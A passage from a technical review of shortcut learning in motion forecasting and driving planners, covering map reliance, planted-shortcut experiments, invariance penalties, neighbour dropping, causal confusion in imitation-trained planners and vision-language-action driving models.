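| Wayformer | Map | 1.36 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| DeMo | Map | 1.28 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| BEVTraj | Cameras and laser | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

BEVTraj matches the best map-based network on nuScenes but is clearly behind it on Argoverse 2, where it does no better than GATraj, which gets no direct information about the road.

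The comparison favours BEVTraj somewhat. Kong and colleagues kept only targets that stay mostly within 35 m of the car carrying the sensors, and cut the maps off at 50 m. To check the effect of the cut, they retested the map-based networks on all targets with different map ranges. On nuScenes, DeMo's best-of-ten error was 0.96 m with 30 m of map, 1.04 m with 50 m and 0.93 m with 100 m. The 50 m map contains everything in the 30 m one, so missing information can't explain its higher error. The increase probably reflects chance differences between training runs, in which case a gap of 0.1 m between two designs is weak evidence that one is better.

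*SIPTraj* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensor-based network that beats four map-based ones on nine of ten measures. Its best-of-ten error on nuScenes is 0.88 m, against 0.99 m for the best of the four. The nuScenes figures for the map-based networks are identical to those Kong and colleagues give for maps cut off at 50 m. With 100 m of map, DeMo's error is 0.93 m, close to that of SIPTraj.

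These small gaps show that a car's own sensors can largely replace a stored map on these benchmarks. They don't show that the road layout is unimportant. The BEVTraj paper describes its model as "HD-map-free, but it is not structure-free", and the model's sensor network was trained to draw maps before it learned to forecast. The gaps also don't show that DeMo or MTR ignores the map, since two designs can reach the same error in different ways. Testing whether a network uses its map requires changing the map that the same network receives.

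### Ignored, over-used or redundant

A small gap between forecasts with and without a map can mean that the network ignores the map or that the map adds little in most scenes. A large gap can mean that the map is valuable or that the network relies on it more than it needs to. Three comparisons help to tell these cases apart:

| | Emptying the map without retraining | Retraining without a map | Scenes where the target changes its motion |
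|---|---|---|---|
| The network ignores the map | Forecasts stay the same | The error stays the same | Forecasts continue the past motion, and a network that uses the map does better |
| The network relies on the map too much | The error rises sharply | Most of the rise disappears | Forecasts follow the map even where it is wrong |
| The map is redundant in most scenes | The error may rise or stay the same | The average error rises only slightly | Most of that rise occurs here |

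ViP3D fits the first row. Trajectron++ fits the third fairly well, because the relative improvement from its context is four times as large in the hardest scenes as on average. AgentFormer fits both the second and the third, which is possible because the map's redundancy depends on the scenes, while reliance on the map depends on the network. If a network always has a perfect map, training does not push it to infer the road layout from the traffic, even if the traffic would be nearly as good a guide.

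A blank map is itself unfamiliar to the network, so a stronger test is to change the road and see whether the forecast changes with it. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari et al., 2022) did this and found that forecasters predicted paths off the altered roads. If a straight road becomes a bend and the forecast still goes straight on, the network either isn't using the map or can't interpret a road of that shape. To test whether a network relies too much on the map, one would put a false bend in the map while the target and the cars ahead drive straight through it. A network that weighs the map properly against the observed motion should still predict a straight path.

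## Which training methods reduce reliance on shortcuts?

It is hard to tell whether a training method has removed a shortcut without knowing which shortcuts the forecaster had learned. In *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by adding a known shortcut. They gave a pedestrian forecaster an extra input that was closely correlated with people's future paths in the training data, then changed the input's scale.

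### A planted shortcut

The group used the ETH and UCY recordings of pedestrians in five places, and a network called STGAT that predicted one path per person. At each time step the network received the person's position and a number that stood for the noise level of the observation:

$$\sigma_t=\alpha\,(\gamma_t+1)$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the squared change in the pedestrian's velocity over eight time steps, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the group set separately for each place. Crowds could produce such a correlation naturally, because they block the sensors' view and make people swerve.

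The network observes only eight steps, so, as the formula is written, each $\gamma_t$ depends on a velocity that the pedestrian has not reached yet. The number therefore gives away part of the answer. These are its values for someone who walks 0.5 m per step:

| | α = 1 | α = 8 | α = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight on | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Turns by 90 degrees | 1.5 | 12 | 96 |

Liu, Cadei and colleagues trained the network in four of five places, with $\alpha$ set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, and tested it in the fifth with values from 1 to 64. It predicted well for values up to 8. At 64, its average error rose to 3.0 m, about three times the error within the training range. In one example, they increased only $\alpha$, keeping the pedestrian's past and true future the same, and the predicted paths abruptly slowed down.

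A network that ignored the number would have predicted the same path every time, so this one relied on it. But part of the failure probably came from 64 being far outside the training range. Shuffling the numbers among pedestrians, with $\alpha$ still between 1 and 8, would have broken the correlation without introducing unfamiliar values.

### Penalising relations that differ between places

Ordinary training pools the recordings from all places and minimises the average error. Liu, Cadei and colleagues kept the places separate and added a penalty:

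$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Big[R^e(\phi,g)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_g R^e(\phi,g)\rVert^2\Big]$$

$R^e$ is the average error in place $e$, $\phi$ is the encoder, $g$ is the decoder, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_g R^e$ measures how quickly the error in place $e$ changes as one adjusts the decoder. It is zero when no small adjustment would reduce that error.

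For example, suppose a forecaster estimates a quantity whose true value is 1 by multiplying the planted number by a weight $w$. The planted number is 1 in the first place and 2 in the second, so the squared errors are $(w-1)^2$ and $(2w-1)^2$. Their average is lowest at $w=0.6$, where the slopes of the two squared errors are −0.8 and +0.8. These cancel, so ordinary training stops. If the planted number is 8 in a new place, the estimate is 4.8 instead of 1.

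The penalty squares each slope before averaging, so the slopes can't cancel, and $w=0.6$ adds $0.64\lambda$ to the loss. Because no single weight is best in both places, a large enough $\lambda$ means the network reaches a lower loss if its encoder discards the number and uses the pedestrian's movement.

With the penalty, STGAT's error changed much less as $\alpha$ rose to 64, and a larger $\lambda$ reduced the change further. Within the training range, STGAT did about as well as it did without the penalty. An earlier method, which estimates the bias in the data and subtracts it, still had an error of about 2.5 m at $\alpha = 64$. These results are good evidence that the penalty reduced reliance on a known shortcut.

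The penalty works only if the shortcut differs between the training locations. Parked cars line the road in all six cities in Waymo's data, so splitting the scenes by city would probably do little to stop a forecaster from inferring the road from those cars. Streets without parked cars would have to form a separate group.

The penalty can also suppress useful information that varies from place to place, such as how much distance people keep from one another. In simulated scenes, Liu, Cadei and colleagues trained a forecaster on pedestrians who kept at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 m apart and tested it on ones who kept 0.6 m apart. Its error was 0.192 with ordinary training and 0.191 with the penalty. Adding a second encoder, which received a longer example of how people in the new setting behaved, lowered the error to 0.112 without the penalty and 0.107 with it. Most of that gain came from information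 the other versions didn't have.

On the original recordings, without a planted input, the penalty lowered the error in the Hotel scene from 0.536 to 0.457 m, averaged over five seeds. Schöller and colleagues had found that the usual direction of travel misled networks in this scene. The penalty may have weakened that shortcut, but nobody checked whether it did. The error is still well above the 0.27 m that Schöller and colleagues reported for the constant-velocity baseline in Hotel, although they scored it somewhat differently.

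### Dropping neighbours during training

With real neighbours, nobody knows which correlations a network has picked up, so a fall in sensitivity is harder to interpret. A network that has learned the right relations should keep its prediction when an irrelevant neighbour disappears and change it when a relevant one does. A network that has only become less sensitive will react less to both, as mostly happened with the information bottleneck that Jost and colleagues tested. (The CAB method pushes the other way, by rewarding a network for reacting to its context whether or not the reaction is right.)

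Roelofs and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, which is to delete some neighbours during training and leave the target's recorded path as the correct answer. They retrained the "All" version of MultiPath++, dropping each eligible neighbour with a probability of 10%, and then tested it by deleting all the non-causal neighbours (minADE in metres):

| Neighbours dropped in training | Intact error | Error after deletion | Average change, up or down | Change as a share of intact error |
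|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Any that the task doesn't ask for | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.209 | 22.0% |
| Static ones among these | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.183 | 22.3% |

Dropping static neighbours reduced the average change in metres by 19% and made the network more accurate, while dropping any neighbour reduced the change by 8% and made the network less accurate. The two methods look equally good in the last column because lower accuracy reduces the ratio even if the average change stays the same.

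A likely reason is that some of the other neighbours influenced the target's motion. If a car brakes behind another one and training deletes the car in front, the network has to predict braking with no visible cause. This teaches it to predict braking when there is no reason to brake, or to rely less on the car in front when one is present. Static neighbours are less likely to influence the target, so after they are deleted, the target's recorded trajectory is more likely to still fit the scene.

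Roelofs and colleagues then used the human labels to drop only non-causal neighbours. They moved about 30,000 labelled validation scenes into the training set and kept the rest for testing. The network's error fell from 0.395 to 0.373 m and its sensitivity fell roughly in proportion, so the relative change decreased only slightly, from 38.0% to 37.0%.

Neither experiment's reported results show whether the retrained networks still responded properly when causal neighbours disappeared. The gain in accuracy suggests they hadn't just learned to ignore all neighbours. However, MultiPath++ tends to overfit, and randomly removing inputs is a common way to reduce overfitting, so the removal could have improved accuracy without correcting any particular relation the network had learned. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest that the network may just have become familiar with emptier scenes.

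Dropping a tenth of the static neighbours is a weak remedy for the parked-car shortcut. On average it leaves nine cars in a row of ten, which show the edge of the road nearly as well as the full row. Deleting the whole row in some training scenes, after checking that none of the cars had affected the target, would be more direct.

### Teaching a network how much each neighbour matters

Liu, Rahimi and colleagues, who had questioned the deletion benchmark, used their simulated pedestrians to train a forecaster as well as to test it. Their method runs the encoder on the full scene and again without neighbour $i$, and measures how far apart the two internal representations are:

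$$d_i = 1-\frac{p_\varnothing\cdot p_i}{\lVert p_\varnothing\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

The vector $p_\varnothing$ represents the full scene, and $p_i$ represents the scene without neighbour $i$. If the two vectors point in the same direction, $d_i$ is zero.

The group added one of two losses to the forecaster's training. The contrastive loss needs only a label for each neighbour, causal or not. It pushes $d$ up for causal neighbours relative to non-causal ones, but treats a slight influence like a strong one. The ranking loss uses the size of the true effect. For two neighbours where $i$ has a smaller effect than $j$, it is

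$$L_{\text{ranking}}=\max(0,\ d_i-d_j+m)$$

with a small margin $m$, which the group set to 0.001. Suppose removing $i$ would shift the target's true path by 0.1 m and removing $j$ would shift it by 0.5 m, but the network has $d_i=0.03$ and $d_j=0.01$. The loss is then 0.021, and training continues to push the two distances until $d_j$ is larger than $d_i$ by at least the margin.

In new simulated scenes, both losses brought AutoBots' estimates of each neighbour's effect closer to the truth than ordinary training did, and the ranking loss brought them closest. The ranking loss also generally gave the lowest prediction errors in denser crowds and in a narrow street, neither of which was in the training data. AutoBots already underestimated causal effects, so lower sensitivity alone would have made its estimates worse. These tests therefore come closest to showing that a network learned better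 relations, though they cover only simulated pedestrians.

Real recordings don't come with known effects, so the group trained the network on two tasks at once. It predicted paths in real recordings while the contrastive or ranking loss acted on simulated scenes. These are its average errors in metres, with one predicted path per person:

| Training of AutoBots | ETH and UCY, a quarter of the real data | ETH and UCY, all real data | Basketball |
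|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.562 |
| Adding simulated scenes | 0.542 | 0.507 | 0.567 |
| Adding simulated scenes, with non-causal neighbours dropped | 0.539 | 0.508 | 0.569 |
| Contrastive loss on simulated scenes | 0.532 | 0.509 | 0.550 |
| Ranking loss on simulated scenes | 0.516 | 0.494 | 0.544 |

The ranking loss lowers the error by 3 to 4%. With a quarter of the real data, its error is 0.516 m, about the same as the 0.517 m from ordinary training on all the real data. Some of the gain on the full data may come from the simulated scenes, since adding them without a special loss lowers the error to 0.507 m.

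The third row is also a rare test of neighbour dropping by a group that didn't invent it. Dropping gave almost no improvement over the plain mixture of real and simulated scenes. This is only weak evidence against the method on city streets, because the simulated scenes contain few non-causal neighbours to drop.

The extra loss might reduce errors by limiting what the encoder can learn, so the smaller errors don't show that knowledge of cause and effect carried over from the simulation. Training with the same loss but randomly shuffled effects would test this. If errors fell just as much, the causal information could not be the reason for the improvement.

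### Letting the network decide who matters

Simulated effects and human labels are both scarce, so other methods have the network sort its inputs without them. Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024), in *CaDeT*, split the attention weights into two sets:

$$a_C=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad a_S=\text{softmax}\!\left(-\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The term inside the first bracket is the network's relevance score for each neighbour or lane, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If two neighbours score 2 and 0, they get weights of 0.88 and 0.12 in the first set of weights and 0.12 and 0.88 in the second. The first set is supposed to collect the causal features and the second the spurious ones. The trained network predicts from the first set only.

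During training, CaDeT repeatedly disturbs the supposedly spurious features by amounts that reflect their normal variation in the data. It then penalises the variance of the resulting errors:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\,\text{Var}_i(L_i)$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss from the causal features alone, and $L_i$ is the loss under disturbance $i$ when the network also receives the remaining features. Three disturbances with losses of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 have a variance of about 0.11, while three losses of 1.0 have a variance of zero. The penalty therefore favours a network whose predictions don't depend on the disturbed features.

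The weakness is that the network itself classifies features as causal or spurious. If parked cars reliably predict the road in the training data, the network can classify them as causal, and the disturbances then never affect them. Liu, Cadei and colleagues note that it is often extremely difficult to separate the factors behind a dataset without labels or strong assumptions.

Ahmadi and colleagues designed CRiTIC, a version of MTR with a separate network that estimates whether each road user influences each of the others. Its output is a gate $A$ between 0 and 1 for every pair, which controls the attention:

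$$(\Phi\odot A)\,V+\alpha\,\big(\Phi\odot(1-A)\big)\,N$$

$\Phi$ holds the attention weights, $V$ holds the information about each road user, $N$ is random noise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. During training, a neighbour with a gate of 0.1 passes on a tenth of its information plus a lot of noise. A further penalty keeps most gates closed, so the network gains most by opening them for neighbours that improve its predictions. After training, the noise is switched off and a threshold determines how many links stay open.

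Both groups tested their networks by deleting the non-causal neighbours from Waymo's scenes. These are the results for networks trained to predict only the car with the sensors:

| Network | Intact error | Error after deletion | Average change as a share of intact error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links open | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links open | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 9.9% |
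| CaDeT | 0.253 m | 0.254 m | 10% |

Ahmadi and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%, which is the fall from 21.5% to 9.9%, but it comes with a 15% higher error on intact scenes. With 4% of links open, CRiTIC probably also cuts off neighbours that matter. Labellers marked 13% of neighbours as causal, so if the target's links are as sparse as the rest, fewer than a third of the causal ones can stay connected. CRiTIC is about as accurate as MTR on Waymo's standard task, though the group doesn't give the share of open links for that task.

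Comparing CRiTIC's gates with the human labels gives better evidence that it identifies relevant neighbours. Precision is the share of open gates that belong to causal neighbours, and recall is the share of causal neighbours whose gates are open. Varying the threshold for counting a gate as open produces a precision-recall curve, and the area under it is 0.373. Random gates would score about 0.13 and perfect ones 1. The gates therefore contain some information about relevance, but Ahmadi and colleagues don't compare them with a ranking by distance, which might score as well.

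CRiTIC was also trained in some places and tested in others on the INTERACTION dataset. The reported improvement of up to 29% is a reduction in the gap between the errors in new and familiar places, from 0.28 to 0.20 m. Most of that reduction came from the error in familiar places rising from 0.14 to 0.19 m, while the error in new places fell only from 0.42 to 0.39 m.

CaDeT has both low sensitivity and low error, so it probably does not simply ignore its surroundings. Its other results are harder to assess. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues trained it on three cities in Argoverse 2 and report a lower error in the unseen cities (0.638 m) than in the ordinary test on familiar ones (0.713 m). Easier scenes in the unseen cities could explain this, although the error of a rival network, Forecast-MAE, rose there from 0.837 to 0.897 m. The paper also reports a lower error for Forecast-MAE, 0.712 m instead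 of 0.837 m, in a different experiment on what seems to be the same ordinary test.

In that experiment, the group made small, deliberately harmful changes to the recorded tracks. CaDeT's average error rose by 0.140 m, but the paper gives an average absolute change in error per scene of 0.087 m. The average absolute change can't be smaller than the change in the average, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two cover different scenes.

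Neither paper reports how its network's predictions change when the causal neighbours are removed, so low sensitivity could mean that the networks react less to all neighbours, causal or not. Comparisons across papers don't help much, because differences between test set-ups can evidently be as large as the gains from these methods. Jost and colleagues, for example, measured a change of 12.7% for an ordinary MTR, less than CRiTIC's 16.0% with a fifth of its links open.

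### Training for missing observations

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training data, which trains the network to predict well from inputs altered in the same way. It doesn't necessarily help with other alterations, so the Eindhoven group's networks, which were retrained on headings that were off by 90 degrees, might still fail when headings are off by 30.

In *Robust Human Trajectory Prediction via Self-Supervised Skeleton Representation Learning*, Arashima, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) measured how far this protection extends across different patterns of missing joints. Their forecaster uses the positions of a pedestrian's joints, which can show that someone is about to turn. They first trained encoders to fill in missing joints. One encoder, trained with the same joints hidden throughout each clip, had an error of 5.8 cm on that kind of gap but 21.5 cm when a whole part of the body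 was missing. Another, trained with a new random selection of joints hidden in every frame, had errors between 3.6 and 6.2 cm on all the patterns tested. Random gaps probably protect against more patterns because they force the encoder to use many different combinations of joints.

The group then compared forecasters in simulated street scenes (average error in metres):

| Training | All joints visible | 20% missing | 60% missing | No skeleton |
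|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.920 | 0.940 | 1.050 | 1.563 |
| With half the joints missing | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.960 | 1.239 |
| With the encoder that had learned to fill random gaps | 0.898 | 0.913 | 1.017 | 2.389 |

Training directly on damaged skeletons made the forecaster almost insensitive to missing joints, but raised its error on complete skeletons by 4%. Arashima and colleagues attribute this insensitivity partly to weaker reliance on the skeleton, because removing the skeleton entirely hurt this network's predictions the least. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since a completely blank skeleton is closer to the training data of a network trained with half the joints blanked. Still, having all the joints evidently improved the forecaster's predictions very little.

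The network even did slightly better, by 3 mm, with a fifth of the joints missing than with none. It had always trained with half the joints missing, so a complete skeleton was less like its training data. This could plausibly explain the difference without any false relation between joints and paths.

The cost on clean input therefore isn't inevitable. Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *SHARP*, avoided most of it when they trained a forecaster for road users that had only just come into view. Their network processes the past in chunks of about a second. For each new chunk it makes one prediction from everything seen so far and another from that chunk alone, and training adds the two losses:

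$$L_{\text{dual}}=L_{\text{stream}}+L_{\text{chunk}}$$

On Argoverse 2, this method lowered minADE from 1.11 to 0.76 m with one second of history and raised it only from 0.63 to 0.64 m with the full five seconds. The network was trained on both long and short histories, whereas the skeleton forecaster was trained only on damaged skeletons.

The result also suggests that much of the original error with short histories came from a lack of training on them, since one second of history contains the same information however the network was trained. DeMo, which was trained on a fixed length of history, shows a similar weakness. When Prutsch and colleagues cut the history from five seconds to three, DeMo's minFDE rose from 1.19 to 1.78 m, while SHARP's rose from 1.20 to 1.44 m.

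These methods prepare a network for missing information, which is easier to recognise than wrong information. A blank joint or a short track is visibly incomplete, but a smooth track with a false speed looks like any other. To find out whether training on some sensor errors protects against others, researchers would have to exclude one type of error from training and then test on it, as Arashima and colleagues did with patterns of missing joints.

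## Do driving planners take the same shortcut?

Many planners learn by imitation, much as forecasters do, although a planner chooses its own car's path instead of predicting someone else's. The network receives one moment of a recorded drive and learns to output the path the human driver took next. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, describes scoring a planner on such recordings as similar to ordinary motion forecasting. But researchers can also let a planner drive in simulation to see whether the rules it learned from recordings work.

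### Recorded and simulated driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of test on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. In the recorded test, called open-loop, the car follows the human's path whatever the planner proposes, and the score depends on how close the proposed eight-second path is to the human's. In the simulated test, called closed-loop, the planner steers the car for 15 seconds, so each decision changes its next input. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule that makes them brake for whatever is in front. All scores run from 0 to 100. The simulated score rewards progress and comfort, and usually falls to zero if the planner causes a collision or drives off the road.

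Suppose a planner steers slightly too far to the right and is 10 cm off after one second. In the recorded test, the next input puts the car back on the human's path, so the error stays at 10 cm. In simulation, the planner continues from the wrong position. If it never corrects itself, it will be 1.5 m off after 15 seconds, in a position that rarely occurs in its training data.

Dauner and colleagues found that planners that did well on recordings often did badly in simulation, and vice versa. A rule-based planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance scored 38 on recordings and 76 in simulation with replayed traffic. A small imitation-trained network scored 86 on recordings and 50 in the same simulation.

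The simulator's traffic is also unrealistic. Replayed vehicles ignore the planner's car and can seem aggressive, while the rule-following ones are too passive. Even the human's recorded drive scores only 94 with replayed traffic and 80 with reacting traffic, so small differences between planners' scores may be a poor guide to how they would compare on real roads.

### Planning without cameras

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much planners on nuScenes gain from their cameras. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives only the car's own speed, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, each with and without the car's own state (averages over the next three seconds):

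| Planner | Distance from the human's path | Collisions with road users | Contact with the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the present speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, with own state | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, with own state | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, without own state | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, without own state | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

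Ego-MLP matches planners that use cameras on the two usual measures, distance and collisions. Those measures barely penalise leaving the road, so Li and colleagues added the last column, which shows how often each planner touches the road edge. Cameras seem to help on this measure, since UniAD touches the edge about half as often as Ego-MLP.

The group then corrupted VAD's inputs separately. Blank images destroyed its ability to detect other vehicles and lanes, but raised the distance only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. Halving the speed it received raised the distance to 3.19 m, and setting the speed to zero raised it to 6.16 m.

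This comparison is uneven because blanking the images removes information, whereas halving the speed gives the planner false information. Any planner also needs to know the car's speed to work out where the car will be in three seconds. A more informative result is that VAD was much closer to the human's path with blank images and its own speed (0.46 m) than with working cameras and no information about its own state (1.25 m).

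Snow, fog, glare and rain in the images lowered VAD's collision rate from 0.33% to between 0.26% and 0.32%. But its paths moved further from the human driver's and touched the road edge more often, so the lower collision rate isn't good evidence that bad weather helps.

Li and colleagues attribute the results largely to the data. The car is driving straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, so continuing as before is nearly always right, much as a straight-line prediction was hard to beat for pedestrians. When they trained a camera planner that wasn't given the car's own state to also recognise the map, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straights. Turns make up only about 13% of the test scenes, so the average collision rate rose.

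### Why more information can make a planner drive worse

A planner that relies on its own speed can fail badly when it has to drive, though the reliance could be harmless if it only reflected easy roads. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains how this failure can happen. In its example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

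The driver brakes because a pedestrian is in the road, and keeps braking while the pedestrian is there. The brake light comes on just after braking starts and goes off just after it ends. In the recording, the light therefore predicts braking well, although it is an effect of braking and not a cause. Suppose the recording lasts 30 seconds at ten images a second, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on makes only two mistakes in 300 images, one when braking starts and one when it ends, so it is right 99.3% of the time without detecting any pedestrians.

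A driving network can learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on, rather than when a pedestrian is ahead. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. Testing on new recordings doesn't expose it, because the human driver's braking still turns the light on. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the network itself has braked, so it never starts braking. If the dashboard had been covered during training, the network would have had to learn to brake for pedestrians.

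A planner can use its own past as a shortcut, just as it can use the light, since a car that was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that is consistent with this problem. A network given its past path predicted held-out human driving better than one without it, but drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in distance is the clearer result.

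De Haan and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by planting a shortcut, as Liu, Cadei and colleagues later did with pedestrians. They trained networks to imitate an expert player of Pong and other games, and in one version they printed on the screen a symbol for the previous action. In Pong, the network with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. The two versions had the same design and demonstrations, so the symbol must have caused the difference.

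They also found a way to remove the shortcut. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs:

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and blanks the others. The network also receives $G$, so it has information about which inputs are missing. De Haan and colleagues then ran the network with different subsets of the inputs and used the total reward to find the best subset. In Pong, this kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol. The method needs inputs that separate cleanly into causes and irrelevant factors, and they tested it only on simple control tasks and games.

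### Planners that drive better without their own past

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, looked for the same problem in nuPlan. They trained versions of one planner with different information about its own car and tested them in 280 scenes:

| Information about the own car | Recorded score | Simulated score, replayed traffic | Simulated score, reacting traffic |
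|---|---|---|---|
| Past two seconds of movement | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Present position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering | 88.55 | 83.19 | 74.79 |
| The same, randomly dropped in training | 87.07 | 86.48 | 80.59 |
| Present position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |

The planner that receives its own past as input imitates the human driver best on recordings but drives worst in simulation. Removing its past, speed, acceleration and steering from the input raises its simulation score with replayed traffic by about 25 points but lowers its score on recordings by nine.

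Part of this gain depends on another training step. Cheng and colleagues slightly displaced the car at the start of training scenes so that the planner would learn to return to the human's path. Without this step, the planner given only its position and heading scored 71.86 in replayed traffic, six points more than the one given its past movement. The displacement raised the first planner's score to as much as 85.99 but didn't improve the second's. Cheng and colleagues suspect that a planner that extrapolates its past movement can't learn to recover from errors.

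Dropping information at random is a compromise between giving it and withholding it. During training, the planner loses its speed, acceleration and steering each with a probability of 75%, so it can't depend on any of them, but it receives them all when it drives. This raised the simulated score by 3.3 points with replayed traffic and 5.8 with reacting traffic. (Another table in the study implies a gain of 9.2 points with replayed traffic, but its baseline scores are identical to those of a planner trained with dropping and without displacement, so that row is probably a mistake.)

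Cheng and colleagues also tested a left turn in which they changed only the steering angle in the input, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians. The ordinary planner's path left the road, while the path of the planner trained with dropping changed less. A single scene is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with the scores.

How much harm comes from giving a planner its own past motion also depends on its other inputs. In the study by Dauner and colleagues, adding past motion to the inputs of a small network without a map lowered its score in simulation with replayed traffic from 50 to 34. When the network also received the centre line of its route, the score fell by only three points.

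Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, show that the training matters as much as the input. They trained planners either by ordinary imitation or by letting them drive in simulation, with a reward at each step for staying close to the recorded human. The part of the reward for position is

$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the distance from the human's position and $\kappa$ is the distance that the human covered in that step. A planner that is exactly in place gets 1. If the human moved 1 m and the planner is 3 m away, it gets about 0.37. These are the simulated scores with replayed traffic:

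| Network | Training | Without own speed, acceleration and steering | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Imitation | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer | Imitation | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Small network | Driving in simulation | 78.79 | 90.38 |

The same information slightly lowers the score after imitation but raises it by more than 11 points after training in simulation. A likely reason is that in simulation, the speed in the input results from the network's own actions. If the network copies that speed while the human brakes, it moves away from the human's path and loses reward, so copying is no longer a good strategy. The 1.3-point loss in the first row could be chance, since Canevaro and colleagues give one score per network, but an 11-point difference probably isn't.

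### How far this carries over to forecasters

The planner results are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the improved forecasts in the deletion experiments. Deleting inputs improved predictions about as often as chance would, and usually made the average worse. Withholding a planner's past improved its average driving by a wide margin. Cheng and colleagues trained each planner on the inputs it would later receive, so unfamiliarity with blank inputs can't explain the gain. Their simulated score also depends much less than minADE on which of several reasonable paths the human took. De Haan and colleagues intervened to test the mechanism, adding the symbol and later removing its influence.

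However, a forecaster doesn't control the car it is predicting. If it wrongly predicts that a car will keep going, the real driver still brakes, and the next input shows the car slowing down. Its error doesn't feed back into its input, so it can't get stuck the way the network with the brake light does.

The target's past motion is also better evidence for a forecaster than a planner's own past motion is for the planner. Another driver may be braking for a child whom the forecaster's sensors can't detect, so the forecaster can learn about the scene from the braking and sensibly assume that it will continue. The same assumption is dangerous for a planner, because its own braking reflects only what it decided earlier.

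The rule still makes a forecaster predict wrongly when the target starts to brake, which is when a warning would be most useful. A forecaster used to steer simulated traffic is also in the same position as a planner, because its predictions become its next input.

### Models that combine vision, language and action

Newer planners are often vision-language-action models, which build on large models trained on images and text. They take camera images and written information, and many write out their reasoning before proposing a path. They seem to take the same shortcut when tested on recorded drives. *OpenDriveVLA* (2025) reports an average error on nuScenes of 0.77 m when the model receives the car's present state and past motion but no images, and 1.34 m when it receives images and past motion but no present state. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) finds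 that replacing every camera image with plain grey leaves the path error essentially unchanged when the model also receives numbers such as the car's speed.

Tests in simulation reveal more use of the images than tests on recordings do. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the image input from Impromptu-VLA. The model's error on recordings rose by 7.1%, while its safety score in simulated emergencies fell by 14.6%. A very blurred image was worse than none, lowering the safety score by 31.5%.

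He and colleagues found that one corruption, cutting the encoded image into blocks and shuffling them, raised the safety score by 8.0% and lowered the collision rate from 76.6% to 73.1%. They suggest that the jumbled scene made the model drive more cautiously. This is plausible because the model crashes in about three quarters of the tests, so almost any extra braking would help. A corrupted image can therefore improve average driving even if the model was not misusing the intact one.

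Cercola, Luo and colleagues (*Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, 2026) tested the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 on pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane. The model's internal representation of the images distinguished the two scenes almost perfectly, but 58.1% of its proposed paths ran into the obstacle. Removing the record of the model's own movement changed its planned driving distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

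In a further test, the model drove towards a stopped car. In the 24 scenes where it had to brake, it slowed by about 2 metres per second on average and still hit the car in 13. When Cercola and colleagues used the car's exact position to correct the path as the model generated it, there were no collisions. The model could therefore produce a braking path, but the information it had picked up about the obstacle had too little influence on its plan.

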